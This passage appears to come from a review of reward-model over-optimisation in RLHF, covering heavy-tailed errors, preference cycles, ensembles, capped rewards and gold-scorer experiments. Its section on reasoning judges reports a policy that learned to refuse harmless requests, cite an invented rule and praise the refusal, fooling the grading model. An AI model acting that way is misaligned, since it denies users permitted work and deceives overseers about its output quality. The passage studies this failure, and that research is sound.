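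The theorem behind this example assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. It does not require quality and error to be independent. For any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small KL divergence. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds.

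These are the errors for which taking the minimum score makes sense. If one of three scorers gives ten extra points by mistake, averaging reduces the error to 3.3 points, but an answer is three times as likely to be affected by such an error as it would be with a single scorer. The minimum removes the error unless all three scorers make it on the same answer. If each scorer makes the error on one answer in 1,000, all three make it together on one in a billion if their errors are independent, but still on one in 1,000 if they learned the mistake from the same data.

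Whether real reward models have such tails is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant, using random token sequences and, for Starling, 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small or medium-sized.

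A developer can remove the risk by capping the reward for any single answer, as MiniMax did by clipping. Capping the average reward would not help, because a policy could still reach that average through a few very large rewards.

### Errors that depend on the answer

If the tails are light, independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues think this failure probably explains the decline found in experiments, but they allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in those experiments had them.

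Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, an answer that scores 10 almost certainly comes from this middle range, because an error of 9 is far more common than a quality of 10. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends to 0 as the minimum score rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the range in which the scorer makes errors. With either limit, quality stops improving while the score continues to rise.

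A larger decline can occur when training leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the scorer learned from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimisation leads to such answers, and that superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. They base this argument on earlier findings and do not prove a theorem.

A constructed example shows how it could happen. Let quality depend on length alone, as 1.2L − 0.1L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. A reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words could learn the straight line 0.3 + 0.8L, which is never wrong by more than 0.1 in that range:

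| Length (words) | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 600 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,200 | 0.0 | 9.9 |

A policy trained against this score improves until its answers reach 600 words, then gets worse and eventually falls below its starting quality. A KL penalty that holds it near 600 words would prevent the decline, but the score doesn't show where to stop. Averaging does not help if the other scorers learned the same line from the same short answers. The scorers' errors could also be nearly independent between 100 and 300 words but almost identical at 1,200, so the error correlation measured on a fixed test set may be far too low for the longer answers the policy learns to write.

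### Preference cycles and Nash learning

The scorers discussed so far give each answer a single number. Some researchers consider this part of the problem and propose training the policy directly on a preference model's comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) write that this approach has "the potential to avoid reward hacking".

Their main example is a population with three equally large groups and three possible answers. The first group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two comparisons. Across the whole population, answer 2 therefore beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2, each with probability 2/3.

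A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle, because the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a tie for every pair. If the first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, answer 1 gets a slightly higher score than the other two. A policy that maximised the score without a KL penalty would then always give answer 1, even though answer 2 would beat it in about 65% of comparisons.

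Munos and colleagues replace the highest score with a different goal:

π* = the policy π that maximises, over all policies, the lowest value of P(π beats π′) for any rival π′

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In this game, two policies each give an answer, and the preference model determines which one wins. With equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, it gives answer 1 35% of the time, answer 2 also 35%, and answer 3 the remaining 30%. A small change in the population therefore changes the policy only slightly.

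In practice they add a KL penalty for both players, which guarantees a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes each player's objective strictly curved, so two different policies cannot both be optimal. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model. They prove that it approaches the equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/T over T steps, but the proof treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for every answer. The proof also takes the preference model as given, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

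That assumption ignores reward hacking. Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a padded one 60% of the time, but a preference model that learned to favour length gives the padded answer a 51% chance of winning. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces the padded answer. This holds even with a thousand answers, if the padded one has a 51% chance of beating each of the others. A reward model with the same mistake would score the padded answer 0.04 higher and lead to the same policy.

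Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, argue that the KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from people's true preferences. They repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest equilibrium, so that the policy reaches the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. But if the learned comparisons are wrong, this also removes the restraint on exploiting their errors.

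Two other arguments for preference models are stronger. The first is that a win probability cannot exceed 1, so no single answer can earn a very large reward. Munos and colleagues note that maximising reward and maximising wins can conflict even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. For example, a policy that scores 0 on 90% of prompts and 20 on the rest has an average reward of 2, but it wins only about 34% of comparisons with a policy that always scores 1. Comparisons therefore protect against heavy-tailed rewards. Converting a reward model's score into a probability of beating a reference answer also bounds the reward, so this protection does not require a preference model.

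Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to need less retraining than a reward model as the policy changes, because a reward model's scores depend on which answers were paired in its training data, while the true probability that people prefer one answer to another does not. They concede that a model trained on finite data can still be less accurate on kinds of answers that are rare in that data, which an optimised policy tends to produce.

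Their summarisation experiment is inconclusive. The best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained with a reward model in 59.8% of comparisons judged by Google's PaLM 2. They warn that the comparison may not be fair, because the two scorers may have differed in quality.

### General preference models

An ordinary preference model needs a separate pass for every pair of answers, and its verdict can depend on their order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads one answer at a time and turns it into a list of numbers, grouped in twos. Each group of two gives the answer a position on a plane, and a fixed formula compares the positions. With a single plane and positions on a circle, the formula is

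P(i beats j) = σ(λ · sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θ is an answer's angle and λ is a weight that depends on the prompt. Swapping the answers changes the sign of the sine, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Three answers at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, and with λ at 0.8 each one beats the previous one with a probability of 2/3, exactly as in the three-group example. Ranking eight answers takes eight passes, as with a reward model.

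Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes this form can reproduce any consistent table of pairwise scores for a finite set of answers. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right table. On cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. On RewardBench, where cycles play no obvious part, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.9 and the matching Bradley-Terry model scored 90.6.

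They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct against both scorers for three rounds, using two methods that favour answers with high average results against the policy's other answers. The results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method and scorer (8B) | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 40.9 | 42.6 | 1,948 |
| SPPO, general preference model | 41.6 | 39.5 | 2,385 |
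| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1,969 |
| GPO, general preference model | 41.5 | 39.0 | 3,249 |

The general preference model raised the raw win rate with both methods, but its policies wrote much longer answers and did worse once the benchmark corrected for length. The model's greater freedom to represent preferences evidently didn't stop the policies from drifting towards longer answers, and may have let the model learn the bias towards length more fully.

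Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the longer answers as exploitation of the benchmark judge's tendency to favour length. But the policies had not been trained against that judge, so the pressure towards longer answers must have come from the preference model or the training method. Umer and colleagues kept the general preference model and changed the training method. They standardise the results on each of three planes separately before adding them. When one plane accounts for a growing share of the variation between answers, a controller lowers that plane's weight and tightens the KL penalty.

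Their policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% with answers of 1,600 tokens, against 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model. Standardising all the planes together lowered the win rate by about four points and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens. Switching off the controller lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and by 8.7 after five. These differences are large, but they come from one starting model and one set of preference data, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

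The theorem is much weaker than the results. It states that the method favours a balanced policy over one that exploits a single plane if the exploiting policy loses more on the other planes, after weighting, than it gains on that one. This follows from adding up the planes, and a single score equal to the same weighted sum would rank the two policies the same way. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their standardisation amplifies whatever biases the preference model already has. The controller cannot correct those biases, because it compares each plane's share of the variation with its share at the start of training. A bias present from the start, or one that grows equally on all three planes, leaves those shares unchanged.

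## Experiments with a gold scorer: single reward models and ensembles

The probability models in the previous section rest on assumptions about scorers' errors, whereas experiments with a gold scorer measure the errors of real reward models. The experimenters treat one strong reward model, the gold scorer, as the truth and use it in place of human raters to label pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, and a policy trains against one or more of them. The gold scorer also grades the policy's answers, but those grades are not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is over-optimising.

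These experiments use a model as the gold scorer because human raters would be very expensive. Tracing one curve requires grades for many answers at many stages of training.

### Over-optimisation of a single reward model

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the first systematic experiments of this kind, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold scorer was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. The training scorers had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

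In one best-of-n run, a 12-million-parameter scorer selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 it selected an answer about tornadoes, and its own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the trend appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold scorer also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole answer above "A sponge", the riddle's usual solution.

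Gao and colleagues measured how hard they had optimised by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this is the log n − (n − 1)/n given earlier, which follows from the ranking of answers. If a share u of the policy's answers score lower than a given answer, taking the best of n makes that answer n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the formula, which is exact when no answers tie and an upper limit otherwise. With 16 samples, the top answers become almost 16 times as likely, and the divergence is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

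Gao and colleagues then fitted the gain in gold score, R, to the square root of the divergence, d = √KL:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors eat into it. Each method and scorer has its own values. For illustration, take a scorer with α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n:

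| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The height of the peak is α²/(4β). Here the peak is at d = 2 and its height is 1. Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain. Going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes 400 times as much computation and makes the answers worse.

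For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has a height of βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08. A slightly better scorer with β = 0.20 moves the peak to 55 nats and raises the gain to 1.48. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show how much a small improvement in the scorer can matter when a policy trains for a long time.

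The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

True quality can fall from the start of optimisation instead of rising first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example with five possible answers and two faulty scorers. One overrates two rare, bad answers. Optimising against it raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as the rare answers come to dominate. The other makes its largest error on an answer the policy already gives half the time, and optimising against it lowers quality immediately. A short training run is therefore safe only if the scorer is accurate on the policy's ordinary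 answers.

### Scorer size, data and the KL penalty

Larger training scorers reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the scorer grew, while β fell steadily. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, so larger scorers seem to make smaller errors on such answers.

More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

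Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the scorer's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its training score and its gold score was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, both small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

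Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a limit of 10 nats, for example, is not equivalent for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the training score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty were no better than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings.

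The formula also suggests that replacing the reward model during training would help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the predicted gold score rises by βd log k. With the illustrative coefficients above, splitting the run in two would raise the predicted gain from 1.08 to 1.82. The calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for very many stages, because each stage would then be short and the formula is inaccurate at short distances.

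### What the gold scorer hides

In this design the gold scorer is right by definition. If it learned from raters to prefer confident answers, a policy's becoming more confident counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because labels can differ from what people actually want.

A gold scorer can also miss a difference entirely. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that an evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the gold scorer did this, a policy could switch from valid proofs to fabricated arguments without any drop in the gold-score curve.

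The labels are also cleaner than human ones, because a single model produced them all consistently. The training scorers shared its GPT-3 architecture, which may have made its preferences easier to learn than people's. For both reasons, the curves could show the peak too late.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* to test whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. Their policy was the open-weight Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts. In most experiments, each had 44 million parameters. The five differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training data. Because human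 raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues repeated the experiments with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the minimum, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. But its scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ at 0.5, lowers its score to 1, and the second answer ranks higher. The second also ranks higher when the minimum score is used, 2.5 against 2.

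In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the mean over-optimised when labels were reversed, but the minimum and the disagreement penalty did not over-optimise with either clean or reversed labels. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and, according to the results section, 75% with noisy ones (the abstract says 70%). These percentages depend on where the gold scorer's scale has its zero point, so the absence of a decline in gold score is more informative.

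The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement between its members reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

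Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean had drawn the policy towards answers that some of the reward models overrated.

Fine-tuning five small reward models takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one, and the ensemble's benefit added to the gains from a larger reward model or more data. Four models did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse. Every model in the ensemble has to score every answer during training, which adds computation. Evaluation was also computationally heavy, as generating and grading 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

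The randomly reversed labels make this an easier test than human mistakes would. All five reward models learned from the same wrong labels, but random reversals don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the resulting errors could differ between models. Human mistakes often do, so all five models would be more likely to make the same errors.

### Different pretraining against different fine-tuning

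Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and which part of the corpus the model read. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

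The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. For summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when models scored the same 16 summaries from the policy, two from the same pretraining run gave the same summary the highest score 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40%.

Models from the same pretraining run also shared more errors than models from different runs. When one model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selections an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored them 1.96 points higher, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 points higher.

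The reward models' scores must be made comparable before taking their minimum or median, because the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same when a constant is added to all of a model's scores. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 12 and 11, the minimum always comes from the first model and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scales comparable by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in every training pair towards zero.

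There was no gold scorer behind their labels, so they graded the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. These are the shares of prompts on which the selected answer beat the starting policy's answer, for scorers of 3 billion parameters:

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
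| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Taking the mean score worked better than taking the minimum, except for some of the smaller scorers on summaries, where the minimum did slightly better. Coste and colleagues found the opposite with noisy labels. The mean also works better in the theoretical model with normal errors, where no scorer makes rare but very large mistakes.

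Reinforcement learning separated the scorers more clearly. The following scores come from dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter scorers, with the mean as the combining rule. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point:

| KL coefficient | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
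| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At a coefficient of 0.1 or more, an ensemble was hardly worth the extra compute. At 0.025, the policy trained on five pretraining seeds did far better than the others, although it too had passed its peak. With the 3-billion-parameter scorers, the single reward model's results fell only slightly at the lowest coefficient, and both ensembles' results were still improving.

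These grades probably overstate the quality of the policies, because the grader was trained on the same human choices as the training scorers. When Eisenstein and colleagues had a prompted PaLM 2 model compare the answers instead, the ensembles still did best, but more of the reinforcement-learning policies got worse as they moved away from the starting point.

The ensembles failed to prevent some changes in the policies' outputs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time, and so did the policies trained against three of its five members. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. On a third task, where the reward measured only whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

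All members of each ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalising disagreement could have detected them. This probably also explains why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. If their gold scorer gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote more of them would have raised its gold score, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues counted the same change as a failure.

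Few developers can pretrain five models just to improve a reward. Developers who use open-weight models can instead start from different companies' base models, which differ in far more than their random seed. Reward models built this way should make more varied errors, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five needs five passes for every answer. Weight averaging needs only one. The developer fine-tunes several copies of a reward model, averages their parameters, and runs the result as a single model:

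θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

For a linear model, averaging the weights would give the same scores as averaging the outputs. In a deep network the two can differ, and the averaged network is not guaranteed to work. The copies need the same architecture and should come from the same pretrained model, because a parameter in one network has no natural counterpart in a network that was pretrained separately. The method therefore cannot use the different pretraining runs that helped most in the experiments above. Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on weight averaging, and on ensembles that train only a small set of added parameters for each member, had covered only models that differ in their fine-tuning seed.

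Averaging the weights also leaves only one score, so a developer can no longer use disagreement between the copies to take a minimum or subtract a penalty. The method cannot merge a reward model with a judge that writes out its assessment, because the two produce different outputs. In practice, it is a substitute for the mean score of several similar reward models and takes less compute.

### Capping each score where it stops being useful

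The ensembles above combine several estimates of the same quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead studies a reward made of different components, each of which may stop being useful at a different score. The paper calls the score above which further increases lower true quality the component's proxy point.

In their small case study, a GPT-2 model learned to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the line matched a reference in wording, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety as the true quality. Training on either component alone first raised this average and then lowered it.

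The components were correlated, so raising one also changed the other, and the two proxy points had to be estimated together. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the results of ten runs and took its highest point, which lay at a different pair of scores from the proxy points measured separately. Using the joint pair as targets gave better results.

In their most successful method, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while each score reaches its target:

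minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average rₖ = θₖ for every component k

Each component has a weight that changes during training. While its average score is below the target θₖ, the weight rises and training pushes the score up. Once the score is above the target, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. A fixed weighted sum would keep rewarding increases above the target.

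This method beat ordinary PPO, although Moskovitz and colleagues had also given PPO ten preliminary runs to find its best fixed weights. When they trained three times as long as planned, the capped policy stayed more stable. Quality levelled off early when the targets were 10% too low and got worse when they were 10% too high. This second result is a concern when applying the method to learned scorers, where it would be easy to misjudge the peak by 10%.

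Finding the targets requires access to the true quality measure and ten runs of 128,000 steps each. A variant that adjusted the targets during training needed only one run of 256,000 steps and still produced strong results. But the range of plausible targets was narrow, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the idea to a language-model reward model. It trained policies without a KL penalty in several runs and compared their scores with those of a gold model. It used the lowest proxy point from these runs as the cap, which is cautious but may give up some improvement. Because it used only one reward model, it did not test whether caps help balance several scorers.

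### DPO-type methods over-optimise too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the fixed preference pairs constrain only some of the scores that its policy implies. Plain DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely. The probability then moves to answers that appear in no pair, whose quality the data don't measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined whether this harms quality. Because there was no reward model to compare, it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human answers in the data set. These win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit them well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

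Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller policies, and those allowed to move less from their starting point, relied more on length as a sign of quality. Win rates judged by GPT-4 reflect its own preferences, so they are a less controlled proxy for quality than the score of a gold model that produced the labels. A decline in these win rates is still useful evidence, because the policies were not trained on GPT-4's verdicts.

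Newer work on current open-weight models mostly keeps the basic design of these experiments and changes the components. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and an older, much smaller OpenAssistant reward model as its "silver" target. Anyone can download these models and repeat the work, which was impossible with the GPT-3 models used in 2022.

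Results with the smaller target are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues could attribute every disagreement to the training scorer because the gold scorer defined the right answers. Here, if Skywork's score rises and OpenAssistant's falls, either model could be wrong. The paper also separately checks its predictions against human ratings and uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge.

The ensembles in the experiments of Coste and Eisenstein contained only reward models that graded one answer at a time and were trained on the same data, with no judges or preference models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers a wider range of training scorers, with trained reward models, fixed rules and judges. Researchers have also used a gold scorer to study the separate question of how policies exploit a judge.

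## Experiments with judges as the training signal

Unlike a reward model, a judge follows written instructions and can reason before grading, which might make it harder to exploit. But the judge also responds to the text it grades, which the policy writes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens over a long training run, using the gold-scorer design of Gao and colleagues with judges in place of reward models.

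### Judges that imitate a gold scorer

The gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a prompt and an answer, it produced reasoning and then a whole-number grade from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these grades, on answers from the Tülu 3 preference data, to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3 models as judges. The judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

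The non-reasoning judges learned to give the gold scorer's grade at once. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold scorer's written reasoning as well as its grade, which is a form of distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's grade − gold grade)² / 81

A judge that gives 5 where the gold scorer gave 8 still receives a reward of 0.89, while an invalid grade receives −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output. The share of malformed outputs, such as text that never stopped, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

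The policies were three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They were trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's expected grade as the reward and no KL penalty in the main runs. The gold scorer then graded their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Preliminary runs had produced answers written to extract high grades. The judges were therefore told to treat any such answer as very poor, and their instructions marked where each answer began and ended.

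### Non-reasoning judges

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most of them eventually received the top grade of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and generally allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models had done for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. A larger judge is both more capable in itself and further ahead of the policy, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* asks which of the two matters. (That paper, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), appeared after the experiments described here.)

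A KL penalty did not help either. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with four penalty coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1, and reward hacking appeared each time. A strong enough penalty would prevent the decline by stopping the policy from changing at all, but none of the coefficients tested kept the improvement while avoiding the decline.

They also tried rubrics, with the gold scorer writing a list of criteria for each prompt. The 14B judge used these lists in its own training and when grading the policy. The rubrics brought its grades closer to the gold scorer's, but the policies still exploited the judge. A rubric gives a judge a better description of what a good answer contains, but the judge must still decide whether a given answer contains it.

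### Reasoning judges and a deceptive policy

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising to the end of training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From these curves alone, reasoning would have appeared to solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B judge. The policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them and add text praising the refusal. It refused one user's request for an essay on habits that lead to success, but the gold scorer treated the invented rule as genuine in its reasoning and graded the answer 9.

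OpenAI had trained the gold scorer to deal with prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the judging prompt several times, adding rules against this exact pattern, but the scorer still failed to detect the deception.

This design uses the gold scorer to define quality, so the result was measured as a large improvement. As Liu and colleagues suggest, the policies probably found an effective strategy late in training, when scores suddenly began rising faster. Some of the slower improvement before then may have been real, but the gold scores cannot distinguish real improvement from higher scores alone.

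### The same policy on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard V2 uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of grading one. Its prompts also come from a different source. The deceptive answers did well there too. The scores below are win rates against a fixed baseline model, with the benchmark's statistical correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
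| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.5 | 9.2 |

In creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and 11 points above GPT-4.1, the judge. The pointwise policy did much worse on hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. A refusal is probably harder to present as the better answer when the other answer contains a solution.

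The policies that started from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B did not reach this level on Arena-Hard, although their gold scores also rose. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. The strategy a policy learns may therefore depend on which outputs it happens to sample during training, and another run could lead to a different one.

Arena-Hard V2 is one of the benchmarks where Nanbeige4.1-3B gained most from its pairwise stage. That gain may be entirely genuine, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm it.

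### Agreement before training

Before any policy trained on them, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the judges' grades matched the gold scorer's on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

agreement = 1 − (average squared difference in grades) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The table multiplies these values by 100 and adds how the policies ended up under the gold scorer:

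| Judge | Agreement | Final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |
| Reasoning, 4B, without distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | In between |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Low |

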